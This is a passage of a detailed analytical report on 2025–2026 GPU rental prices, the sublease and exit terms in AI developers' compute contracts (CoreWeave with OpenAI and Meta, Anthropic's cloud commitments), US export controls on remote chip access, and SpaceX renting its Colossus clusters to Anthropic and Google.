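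Some people in the industry thought $2 was already unsustainable. In an online exchange with dijit about the essay, latchkey, who was building a business renting out AMD's rival chips, argued that anyone offering H100s at that price was either losing money or running an unreliable service. He had an interest in higher prices, but his argument was a reason to expect the fall to slow, since companies stop adding capacity that loses money.

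The fall did slow down. The midpoint for one-year contracts was $2.00 when Cheah wrote. Falling 40 per cent a year, it would have reached $1.20 by late 2025 and $0.72 by late 2026. Instead it fell no lower than $1.70, and by October 2026 completed H100 rentals at neoclouds averaged $2.74.

The difference can determine whether an owner recovers the purchase price. Suppose someone bought an H100 for $50,000 in late 2024 and rented it out on one-year contracts with no gaps. If rents had kept falling by 40 per cent a year, the owner would have collected about $40,400 over five years. At actual rents, the first two years brought in about $32,400, and a third year at $2.74 an hour would add $24,000. The owner would recover the purchase price during that third year, though not yet the cost of electricity.

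Cheah's advice to rent instead still worked well for about a year. Customers who followed it could sign one-year contracts for around $2 or less through 2025, but those who needed to renew in March 2026 had trouble finding any chips. He correctly predicted that cheap H100s would help open-weight models spread and might set off a wave of AI applications. That wave helped end the slump he was describing.

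AINews concedes that the low prices "did not last", and cites a claim by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that H100s had become worth more than they were three years earlier. SemiAnalysis's own figures do not support this for rents, since its one-year rents in April 2026 were still well below those of early 2023. The claim makes more sense if it refers to the value of the work an H100 can do, which had grown as models and software improved.

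### The recovery, chip by chip

One-year rents barely moved between October 2025 and January 2026. Rents on new contracts passed $2 an hour in late January and rose another 15 to 20 per cent by the second half of February. They were heading for a similar rise in March, when the midpoint reached $2.35. On-demand H100s sold out in February. By March, SemiAnalysis found it almost impossible to rent H100s, H200s or B200s for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Resale had added to the surplus in 2024, but customers were now adding to the shortage by keeping on-demand chips, even after price rises, because they might not get them back.

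SemiAnalysis' public contract figures stop in April 2026. After that, the best record comes from indexes of completed rentals, which cover shorter commitments. Ornn's H100 index reached a record $2.94 on 25 May and then slipped by 3 to 9 per cent, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). It then rose 22 per cent in a month, from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on 7 September, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). EconoTimes gives an index price of $2.74 for 16 October, which suggests that the September peak was brief, though that index may cover different rentals.

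Rents for the newer chips rose more, as the table shows. The H200's starting price is Tunguz's B200 price minus the gap he reports between the two chips.

| Chip | Kind of price | Earlier | Later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contracts, midpoint | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.40, April 2026 | 41% |
| H100 | Ornn index | $2.69, early August 2026 | $3.28, 7 September 2026 | 22% |
| H200 | Ornn index | About $3.15, April 2026 | $4.56, 7 September 2026 | 45% |
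| B200 | Ornn index | $2.31, early March 2026 | $6.75, 7 September 2026 | 192% |
| B300 | Posted on-demand | $5.20, April 2026 | $9.32, early November 2026 | 79% |

The B300 figure is the roughest because it compares computedesk's average of neocloud listings with Sarı's median from a different set of providers. The B200's rise looks steeper because it started from an unusually low price.

Several providers raised their posted prices in the autumn. Nebius increased its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). IntuitionLabs found that Nebius's H100 rate rose from $3.85 to $4.50. Between August and October, Runpod raised its main H100 rate from $3.29 to $3.99, and Amazon raised its US price for H100s reserved and prepaid for a set period from $5.19 to $5.97. Lambda charged $3.99 for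 an H100 that had cost $2.99 in 2025, while CoreWeave still charged $6.16, the same as the year before. Some of these increases came after the September peak in completed rentals, so a seller who took them as a sign of rising rents would have missed the peak. By late November, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, in The Information, reported a sudden surplus.

Rents did not recover for every old chip. Sarı's median posted rent for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. H100 rents recovered because the chip could still run current models at a reasonable cost. A long enough contract would leave a developer with chips that can no longer do so.

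### Agents, memory and loans

Demand from AI agents is the most visible cause of the recovery. An agent works through a task in many steps and calls the model at each one, so it uses far more computing than a chatbot answering a single question. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later, helped by its coding agent, Claude Code. Image and video generation added to the demand. SemiAnalysis reasons that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents can rise a long way before customers cut back. The firm bases that estimate largely on its own heavy use of Claude, so it may not hold for an average customer.

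Tunguz found that B200 prices jumped around the time of each major model release from September 2025 onwards. This is weak evidence that the releases caused the jumps, because developers released models so often that almost any jump would have fallen near a release. He also acknowledged that changes in supply affected prices.

Demand for agents does not fully explain why customers wanted H100s, since newer chips ran large models far more efficiently. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, could produce up to 30 times as many tokens per second on the most advanced work as the H100's generation had a year earlier. Yet in September 2026 a B200 rented for only about twice as much as an H100, partly because H100s remained good value for some training work and many customers couldn't get Blackwell chips. *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market*,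 an article from the chip lender USD.AI, reports that the new capacity filled up while the older chips stayed in use, although people had expected Blackwell to free up H100s and bring their rents down.

Higher memory prices made it harder to add supply. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory to rise to about four times their year-earlier level for one and five times for the other. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because they would no longer make enough profit at the higher purchase price.

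Use of AI agents and memory prices both rose sharply in January 2026, so timing alone cannot show which one raised rents. But customers took up nearly all the spare capacity in January and February while rents were rising, so demand must have grown. If more expensive servers had been the only change, customers would have rented fewer chips than they otherwise would as rents rose. Higher memory prices then prolonged the shortage by holding back the new clusters that would normally have ended it.

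Tighter lending probably played a smaller part. Neoclouds borrow to buy chips, so stricter lending means fewer chips to rent later. The USD.AI article reports that after several companies had to restructure, lenders began to demand more income relative to debt, stricter loan conditions and sometimes insurance or take-or-pay contracts. In September 2026, The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* described higher interest rates and growing investor scepticism. Feeley's *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's claim in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that depended on AI data centres. Musk's SpaceX competes with those companies and had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs.

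This evidence is mixed, and most of it dates from well after the spring jump in rents. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported in September that GPU supply had "gone to zero" but described investors as still eager to put money into the business. A loan refused in September would have paid for chips arriving months later, so tight credit might matter more for rents in 2027. It could raise them by limiting the supply of new chips, or lower them if neoclouds short of cash cut prices to fill their clusters quickly.

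Chips remained scarce for some buyers after the September peak. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that startups that run models for others on rented chips were struggling to find enough of them, and that some had begun buying chips instead.

### A backtest of H100 contracts

The table shows how these swings would have affected a developer that had a long H100 contract and needed to rent out its chips. It divides the market rent at four later dates by the contract rent. A ratio of 0.56 means the developer could have recovered at most 56 per cent of what it owed, and only if it found a tenant for every hour and paid no fees. A ratio above 1 means it could have made a profit.

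The contract rents are midpoints from SemiAnalysis' one-year survey, except in the first row, which uses $4, the bottom of the range Cheah reports for long contracts in 2023. The calculation assumes that each contract was still running at the later dates. The first three market rents also come from the one-year survey. The October 2026 market rent is the $2.74 from completed neocloud rentals, so that column is less comparable.

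| Contract signed | Contract rent | Late 2024 ($2.00) | October 2025 ($1.70) | April 2026 ($2.40) | October 2026 ($2.74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, three to five years | $4.00 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.80 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | – | 0.87 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
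| October 2025 | $1.70 | – | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.61 |

Whether a developer could sublet at a profit depended heavily on when it signed its contract. A developer that committed during the 2023 shortage would have lost money on a sublease at every date in the table, even after the recovery. One that signed in October 2025 could have rented out the same kind of chip a year later for 61 per cent more than it was paying. Developers tend to sign their largest contracts when they most fear running out of chips, which is also when rents are high, so the 2023 rows may be a better guide to contracts from the summer of 2026 than the 2025 rows.

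How much a developer recovers also depends on the date and length of the sublease. Suppose a developer paying $3.05 paused in October 2025. A one-year sublease at $1.70 would have recovered 56 per cent of its rent for the year. Two six-month subleases, the second starting in April 2026 at $2.40, would have recovered 67 per cent, if six-month rents had matched one-year rents. In a falling market, the longer sublease would have been better.

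Some real contracts did better than the table suggests. According to a16z's *Charts of the Week*, CoreWeave customers renewed H100 contracts in 2025 at only about 5 per cent below the original value. That is a ratio of 0.95, compared with about 0.6 in the table that year for contracts from 2023 and early 2024. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of H100 contracts renewing at exactly the rate agreed two or three years before. But these customers already had their data and software on the cluster and would have had to pay to move. The examples also include only customers who renewed, and those who thought the price too high presumably left. A developer looking for a new tenant could not count on getting similar rates.

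Short subleases might have done better still in late 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) found that CoreWeave was earning about $40 million per megawatt per year on commitments of three to six months, while five-year contracts at other companies paid $9.7 million to $18.7 million. A developer that could rent at the five-year price and sublet at the short-term price would have taken in two to four times its rent. But the contracts cover different chips, and some of the five-year deals may date from when rents were lower. CoreWeave also earned its price during a shortage, on capacity it chose to sell for short periods. A developer offering tens of thousands of GPUs at once would probably have had to accept less.

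## May a customer sublet or hand back the capacity it has contracted?

A developer can profit from the gap between long-term and short-term rents only if its contract lets someone else use the chips. CoreWeave has disclosed two large customer contracts, one with OpenAI and one with Meta, in filings to the US securities regulator. Both forbid the customer from letting others use the chips unless CoreWeave agrees. Anthropic's largest cloud agreements, with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, commit it to spending a minimum amount whether or not it needs the capacity.

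### CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025 and covering bare-metal servers, bars OpenAI from renting, leasing or reselling any part of the service or hardware to a third party "unless mutually agreed". Its December 2023 agreement with Meta requires CoreWeave's written approval before Meta rents out the service or transfers any of its rights. Neither clause requires CoreWeave to have a good reason for refusing. The standard public terms for CoreWeave's ARENA service are stricter and ban customers from selling, transferring or sublicensing access.

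Assignment also needs consent, but both contracts forbid either side from unreasonably withholding it. CoreWeave would struggle to justify refusing Microsoft as a replacement for OpenAI, but could more easily refuse a startup with little revenue. OpenAI can also transfer the contract without consent to a company in its own group or to a buyer of substantially all its assets. In either case it must transfer the whole agreement, including every order under it, so this exception doesn't help a developer that wants to hand over one cluster and keep the rest. CoreWeave redacted the next sentence of the contract, which may add conditions.

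Both contracts limit the customer to using the chips for its own business. OpenAI's contract expressly includes providing services to its customers, so OpenAI could stop training on a CoreWeave cluster and run ChatGPT there without asking for consent. It might even be able to run other companies' models for a fee, because the resale ban exempts the "Customer Environment", which is whatever OpenAI sets up on the servers. The more control those companies had over the servers, the more the arrangement would look like resale, and OpenAI would probably need consent to give a tenant bare-metal access to 20,000 GPUs. Meta's contract has no exception for the Customer Environment.

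In their unredacted text, neither contract lets the customer leave early because its plans have changed. Either side can terminate if the other becomes insolvent, or commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. In OpenAI's contract, another redacted sentence follows those grounds. OpenAI can also cancel an order if an event outside the parties' control, such as a natural disaster or a government restriction, interrupts the service for 30 days. A voluntary pause would not qualify. Even a government order to stop training might not, since CoreWeave could still supply the chips and OpenAI would still owe the fees.

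### What an early exit costs

Under its contracts with CoreWeave, Meta would owe all the remaining fees on all its orders if it stopped paying and CoreWeave terminated. CoreWeave could then transfer or sell the servers it had reserved for Meta, and would deduct the revenue from what Meta owed.

Suppose a customer has 24 months left on 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, so it owes $438 million. If CoreWeave takes three months to find a new tenant, who pays $2.00 an hour for the other 21 months, the new rent comes to about $307 million. The customer's net cost is $131 million, or 30 per cent of what it owed. In general, the net cost per GPU is 730 × [pT − q(T − d)], where 730 is the average number of hours in a month, p is the old hourly rent, q the new one, T the number of months left and d the number of months the chips are idle.

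That calculation assumes that the new customer's rent counts towards the debt, but the wording of both contracts leaves some doubt. They reduce the debt by revenue from "transfers or sales" of the servers, but list setting the servers up for a new customer as a separate option. On a strict reading, CoreWeave could collect rent from the new customer and still demand the full balance from the old one. A court might well reject that reading, but a customer negotiating its exit would have to allow for the risk.

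OpenAI has better protection than Meta in one respect. Its contract requires CoreWeave to use "best efforts" to transfer or sell the servers, whereas Meta's merely allows CoreWeave to do so. CoreWeave can still refuse commercially unreasonable terms. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave is not trying hard enough, the two chief executives have to agree on what more it should do. On termination, OpenAI would owe a payment and would have to keep paying for the service during a transition period. CoreWeave redacted the size of the payment and the length of the period, so outsiders can't calculate the cost of OpenAI's exit.

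Deliberately defaulting would be a bad way for a developer to get out of a contract. Meta, for example, would owe the fees on every order at once, while income from new tenants would arrive monthly. Default would also alarm the developer's other suppliers. But these clauses give both sides a starting point for negotiating a settlement, which is the remaining rent minus what the provider can expect to earn from the chips.

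That difference shrinks as rents rise. In September 2026, a provider could have rented out many older clusters for more than their customers were paying, so it should have been willing to take them back for little or no fee. But neither contract promises the old customer a share of any profit, so handing chips back can recover at most the full rent, while a sublease in a rising market can earn more. After a sharp fall in rents, the provider would demand a large payment to let the customer go.

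### Anthropic's spending commitments

Anthropic's prospectus gives less detail about resale than about the amounts the company must spend. Under the agreements listed in the amended version, Anthropic must spend a minimum of $44.9 billion with Microsoft, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google, as Sean reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, the Google agreement runs until July 2033, the Amazon agreement until April 2036 and the Microsoft agreement until May 2033. Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft never delivers the capacity. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject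 to some adjustments and exceptions.

A commitment of this kind is a promise to buy a certain amount of service over several years. Some of the money may not be tied to a particular block of chips that Anthropic could offer to a subtenant. But Anthropic might have more freedom over when it spends the money than it would with a fixed cluster. The minimum it must spend with Google averages about $1.5 billion a month from November 2026. If Anthropic spent half that for three months, it would fall about $2.3 billion behind, and could catch up by spending 2 per cent more in each of the remaining months.

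This works only if Google measures the spending over the whole life of the agreement. Annual minimums or fixed reservations within the commitment would remove most of the flexibility. Sean adds that Anthropic pays only as its suppliers deliver the capacity, so a pause before a large delivery would cost less at first than one just after it.

The public documents don't show whether Google or Amazon has agreed to any resale. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, but not the main cloud service agreements. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial documents it did file, including the price per group of chips. Google and Amazon would have reason to refuse a sublease, because it would compete with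 their own sales of computing capacity.

Some of Anthropic's other commitments are less flexible than they look. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) reports total commitments of about $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion is conditional or open to termination. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expects to pay in the year after September 2026, however, only about $4.3 billion falls into that category. Many of the conditions concern whether the supplier can deliver. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Finding a danger in a model would not release Anthropic from any of the commitments described here, though it could use the 90-day notice clause in its SpaceX contracts.

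Anthropic's own customers have more freedom. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic used its freed chips to serve these customers, they might stop spending while it still owed rent on the chips.

### Why lenders care who the customer is

When cloud companies and data-centre owners borrow against a contract, lenders look closely at the customer who signed it. By June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic's promise to pay lets the owners finance the sites.

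CoreWeave has borrowed on the same basis. According to a loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, CoreWeave transferred part of an earlier contract with OpenAI, dated March 2025, to one of the borrowers, so the lenders' security included OpenAI's obligation to pay. Under Meta's contract with CoreWeave, Meta also cannot reasonably refuse to let CoreWeave transfer the contract to an affiliate that will use it to finance an order, as long as the affiliate passes Meta's supplier checks.

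A new customer with weaker credit makes the loan riskier, even if it promises the same rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on $24 billion of the debt, which Broadcom had promised to support if Anthropic defaulted, but wanted 8.5 per cent on $4.5 billion without that promise. Part of the gap arises because the supported lenders also get their money back first. On a $1 billion loan, a gap of 2.75 percentage points costs $27.5 million a year. A provider asked to accept a weaker customer would expect someone to cover a cost like that.

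Lenders sometimes let a developer pay later without giving up their claim. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash for chip rent. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during a breach. If Anthropic could use the notes during a pause, it could put off paying cash, but at the normal rate $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.09 billion after a year.

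### What consent would require

A developer that sublets its capacity stays liable to the provider. Under New York law, which governs both CoreWeave contracts, assigning the contract does not normally end that liability either. The developer is released only if the provider agrees to a novation, in which a new customer fully replaces the developer in the contract.

Providers have little reason to release the developer from liability for free, because they could then no longer pursue it if the new tenant stopped paying. In the earlier example of $438 million in remaining rent, a provider that saw a 10 per cent chance of the tenant defaulting, and expected to lose half the rent if it did, would need about $22 million to cover the expected loss. It might accept a guarantee or a large prepayment instead. A developer that wants consent quickly will probably have to stay liable.

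The developer also needs permission to show a prospective tenant the contract terms. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave makes its own terms and those of every order confidential. Once CoreWeave has agreed to the disclosure, its lenders and any company that has promised to support the debt may need to approve the tenant. The parties then have to agree who receives the rent, who repairs broken servers, and how the developer gets its chips back when the pause ends.

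Subletting also exposes the developer to extra legal risk. Under its contract with CoreWeave, OpenAI is responsible for everything that users do in its environment. It must also compensate CoreWeave for claims arising from unlawful use, and the contract's general cap on liability does not apply to those claims. A careful developer would want the same promise from its subtenant, but a small company might be unable to cover the claims after a serious cyberattack.

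CoreWeave would also consider signing the tenant directly. It could take the chips back, charge the tenant more than the developer would have, and give the developer a credit towards its bill. This could suit a developer in a hurry better than a sublease, because CoreWeave already has a sales team and access to the hardware. The developer would need to agree on a minimum credit in advance, because CoreWeave could otherwise fill its own empty servers first.

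### Putting a new tenant on the cluster

Even with consent, the cluster may not suit anyone else. Under OpenAI's contract, CoreWeave needs written consent to change the agreed technical specifications. Some of CoreWeave's systems follow specifications that OpenAI supplied, and the contract treats the results of security tests on those systems as confidential to both companies. A tenant with different needs might have to pay for changes. The tenant might also learn more about OpenAI's designs than OpenAI would like, especially if it were a competitor.

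The handover needs more care with bare-metal access, because a tenant works directly on the servers. The developer would have to delete its model weights and data, replace its passwords and keys, and disconnect the cluster from the developer's own network. If CoreWeave terminated the contract, it would have to remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information before passing the servers on. In a sublease, that work would mainly be the responsibility of OpenAI, which is already responsible for securing its own environment.

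A new tenant also needs time to copy its data. A tenant with 20 petabytes of training data and a connection of 100 gigabits per second would need more than 18 days, even at full speed. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 would have ended before that tenant could start. Customers who run finished models have much less to copy, so they are better tenants for a short pause.

Google's and Amazon's chips need particular software, which rules out many tenants. But Google's TPUs no longer have to sit in Google's own cloud. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic is leasing more than a gigawatt of them for use at five sites run by Fluidstack, a data-centre company. A new tenant at those sites would need agreements about both the racks and the buildings. At one site, Lake Mariner, TeraWulf owns the buildings and Fluidstack rents them for an initial ten years, twice as long as the chip lease. Google has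 agreed to support the building lease if Fluidstack defaults. Replacing Anthropic could therefore require approval from several companies and their lenders.

Amazon's Trainium chips are probably a large part of Anthropic's fleet, and Anthropic uses them through Amazon's cloud. Any subtenant would in practice have to be an Amazon customer too, and Amazon could serve it without Anthropic. Negotiating to return the capacity to Amazon would be more realistic than subletting it, though Amazon would have to find customers able to use the chips.

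### Checking new users against export controls

The United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Under the rule, a data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers a company based elsewhere if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

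Sources disagree about when the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 19 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay. The law firm wrote after the government published the rule, so a developer should assume it already applies.

The rule gives providers a strong reason to approve every new user themselves, because one large Chinese-owned subtenant could create a licence requirement for chips at the provider's site. OpenAI also promises CoreWeave that it will not resell the service in breach of US sanctions. If it sublet capacity, OpenAI would need to know who owned the subtenant and forbid the subtenant to rent the capacity to anyone else without permission.

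These checks favour a direct deal with one large tenant over selling through a marketplace, because a developer can investigate one company's ownership in detail more easily than it can vet thousands of people renting a GPU for an afternoon. For those renters, it would have to rely on the marketplace's checks. The rule also excludes some companies that might have paid well for the chips.

### Owners, tenants and customers with spending commitments

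A developer that owns its data centre and chips can rent them out without a landlord's permission, though it may need its lenders' permission. It can also sell the chips, but the November rule makes that harder in some countries. Morrison Foerster reports new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying US-owned buyers.

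| Holder | What it holds | Can it rent out idle capacity? | What it owes during a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a data centre and its chips | The building and hardware | Yes, within its loan terms and export controls | Loan payments, staff and some power |
| Neocloud customer, on terms like OpenAI's | Use of particular servers | Only with the provider's consent, though it can sell its own AI services | The full rent |
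| Hyperscaler customer, on terms like Anthropic's | A commitment to spend a minimum amount | Probably only under a new agreement, though it can serve its own customers | The minimum, with timing that depends on the contract |

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. But it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and it leases much of its planned capacity. Running a data centre would give Anthropic more control over access and security, but not the right to sublet chips that belonged to someone else and served as collateral for a loan.

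A hyperscaler customer that has no right to resell its capacity can still negotiate by offering future business. Anthropic could offer Google an extra year of spending in return for a lower minimum spend during a pause. Google would be more likely to accept if it had other customers waiting for the chips, and if it expected Anthropic to resume training soon.

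## What have AI developers earned by renting out their surplus?

SpaceX has reported earning more from surplus chips than any other AI developer. It became an AI developer in February 2026, when it merged with xAI, the maker of the Grok models. It owns two very large clusters, Colossus 1 and Colossus II, so it could rent them out without a cloud provider's consent. In May and June 2026 it signed contracts with Anthropic and Google worth a combined $2.17 billion a month. Fortune (2026) put the total at about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025.

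### SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google

SpaceX and Anthropic signed their computing deal on 3 May, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. At first, they said it covered only Colossus 1, the older cluster. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reported that Anthropic would get all of that cluster, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month. On 20 May, SpaceX disclosed the price in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in May and June while SpaceX handed over the chips. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over the full term, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic had firmly committed to only a small part of that sum.

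SpaceX's amended prospectus in June, the *S-1/A*, put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across both clusters, together with ordinary processors, storage and networking. It also specified that neither side could give notice during the first three months, which made the minimum commitment about six months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a post in which Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described the deal as a 180-day lease and added, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's."

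On 5 June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs. It would pay a reduced fee until the end of September, while SpaceX brought the chips into service. If SpaceX missed the 30 September delivery deadline, Google could wait one more month and then either cancel or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. After 2026, either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

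The Anthropic deal then more than doubled. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, describes commitments to SpaceX of up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either side can still leave with 90 days' notice, but neither can give that notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Anthropic therefore could not leave the first before about April 2027 or the second before the end of May.

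In November, *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) relayed New York Times figures of about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic and $800 million from Google. The Anthropic figure matches the rate for full delivery, so it may overstate what the company was paying in November. The Google figure is below the $920 million that EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026) still gave on 28 November. SpaceX may have delivered late and Google may have taken fewer chips, in which case $800 million would correspond to about 96,000 GPUs. The figure may also be a loose estimate.

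### Why the chips were spare

SpaceX had built more capacity than Grok's users needed. Harrison Rolfes of the data company PitchBook told Axios that Grok's user base "never grew into" Colossus 1. xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, but SpaceX rented part of that cluster to Anthropic too.

Colossus 1 may also have been easier for xAI to give up because it contains a mixture of chips. Wccftech reports that the mixture includes H100s, H200s and GB200s, and suggests that xAI was glad to leave it behind. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, so the faster ones wait for the slower ones. A company serving a model to customers can avoid most of this waiting by running separate copies of the model on each type of chip.

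Axios also cites a report by The Information that xAI was using only 11 per cent of its chips' potential. Chips can be busy all day and still score that low if their software is inefficient, so the figure doesn't mean that 89 per cent of them stood idle. Denain and Wu's range for a normal training run was only 15 to 35 per cent. Axios acknowledges that the 11 per cent figure could reflect weak demand, inefficient use or both.

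The chips promised to Google were probably not spare. Cape Fear Advisors argues that a company with 110,000 GPUs already running would have charged the full fee immediately, and that by waiting from July to October SpaceX gave up about $2.76 billion. The wait could also reflect the time a new customer needs to get set up, or a discount like the one Anthropic got for its first two months, but the delivery deadline is hard to explain unless SpaceX still had chips to install. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX's computing capacity had reached 1.4 gigawatts by the second quarter, up from 0.4 a year earlier. The Google contract is therefore better evidence of the price of new capacity than of the price a developer can get for chips it has stopped using.

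SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 quickly. Musk met Anthropic's senior leaders about a week before the companies announced the deal, and the full fee was due from July, two months after they signed. By 30 June, the cloud agreements SpaceX signed that quarter had brought in $1.6 billion. Anthropic was an unusually keen customer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it had planned for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at a rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, leaving it short of computing capacity.

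### The rent per GPU-hour

SpaceX's published terms give a monthly fee and a number of GPUs, but no hourly rent. The averages in the table are the monthly fee divided by the number of GPUs and by the hours in a month.

| Assumption | Monthly fee | GPUs | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first fee, if it bought only Colossus 1 | $1.25 billion | 220,000 | $7.78 |
| Anthropic's first fee, both clusters | $1.25 billion | 325,000 | $5.27 |
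| Google's contract fee | $920 million | 110,000 | $11.46 |
| Google's fee as reported in November, if the number of GPUs was unchanged | $800 million | 110,000 | $9.96 |

The $7.78 figure arose because the companies released their details in stages. The passage of the May prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted gave the fee but not the number of GPUs. Commentators such as Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, matched the fee with the 220,000 GPUs that Anthropic had announced for Colossus 1. But the fee also paid for about 105,000 GPUs in Colossus II, so $5.27 is the better estimate.

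Even $5.27 an hour was well above most rents at the time. In April 2026, the midpoint for one-year H100 contracts was $2.40, and B200s averaged $3.82 in private deals. At those prices, 325,000 H100s would have cost $569 million a month, and the same number of B200s $906 million. SpaceX charged $1.25 billion a month for a fleet that included many H100s and H200s, almost exactly what 325,000 B200s would have cost at the neoclouds' listed average of $5.24 with no bulk discount.

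The average may combine very different prices for old and new chips. If Anthropic paid $11.46 an hour for each GPU in Colossus II, the rate Google agreed to a month later, those GPUs would account for about $878 million of its monthly fee. The remaining $372 million would work out to $2.31 per GPU-hour for Colossus 1, which is close to the going rate for an H100. This split is a guess, since SpaceX has not published separate prices, but it shows that the whole premium could have come from the newest chips. A developer with mostly H100s might therefore earn much less than the $5 an hour that SpaceX averaged.

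Contract length also helps to explain the price, since Anthropic could leave after about six months. Colossus 1 supplies about 300 megawatts for 220,000 GPUs. If the chips in Colossus II draw as much power each, Anthropic's first fee to SpaceX came to about $34 million per megawatt per year, a little less than the roughly $40 million that CoreWeave earned on commitments of three to six months.

Google's rent is harder to explain. It was more than twice the $5.20 that neoclouds were listing for a B300 in April, and 23 per cent above the median posted on-demand rate in early November, after months of rising prices. The fee also covers other hardware, and The Next Web reports that Google wanted "bridge capacity" for a surge in demand for its business AI service. Alderson guesses from the price that the chips are GB200s. He also notes that Google owns a large stake in SpaceX, which gave it a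 reason to help raise the company's valuation just before the listing. Musk said in November that Google wanted more capacity. If so, Google probably didn't agree to the price only to help SpaceX, though Musk has an interest in advertising demand.

The two companies have not published the number of GPUs in the enlarged Anthropic deal, so outsiders cannot calculate the rent per GPU. The extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 GPUs at Google's rate, or about 480,000 at Anthropic's original average rate.

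### How much SpaceX has collected

SpaceX's accounts show $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE, but the Anthropic and Google deals would have brought in about $75 billion over their full terms. The notice clauses probably explain most of the difference, since SpaceX could not count money as contracted if a customer could leave before owing it.

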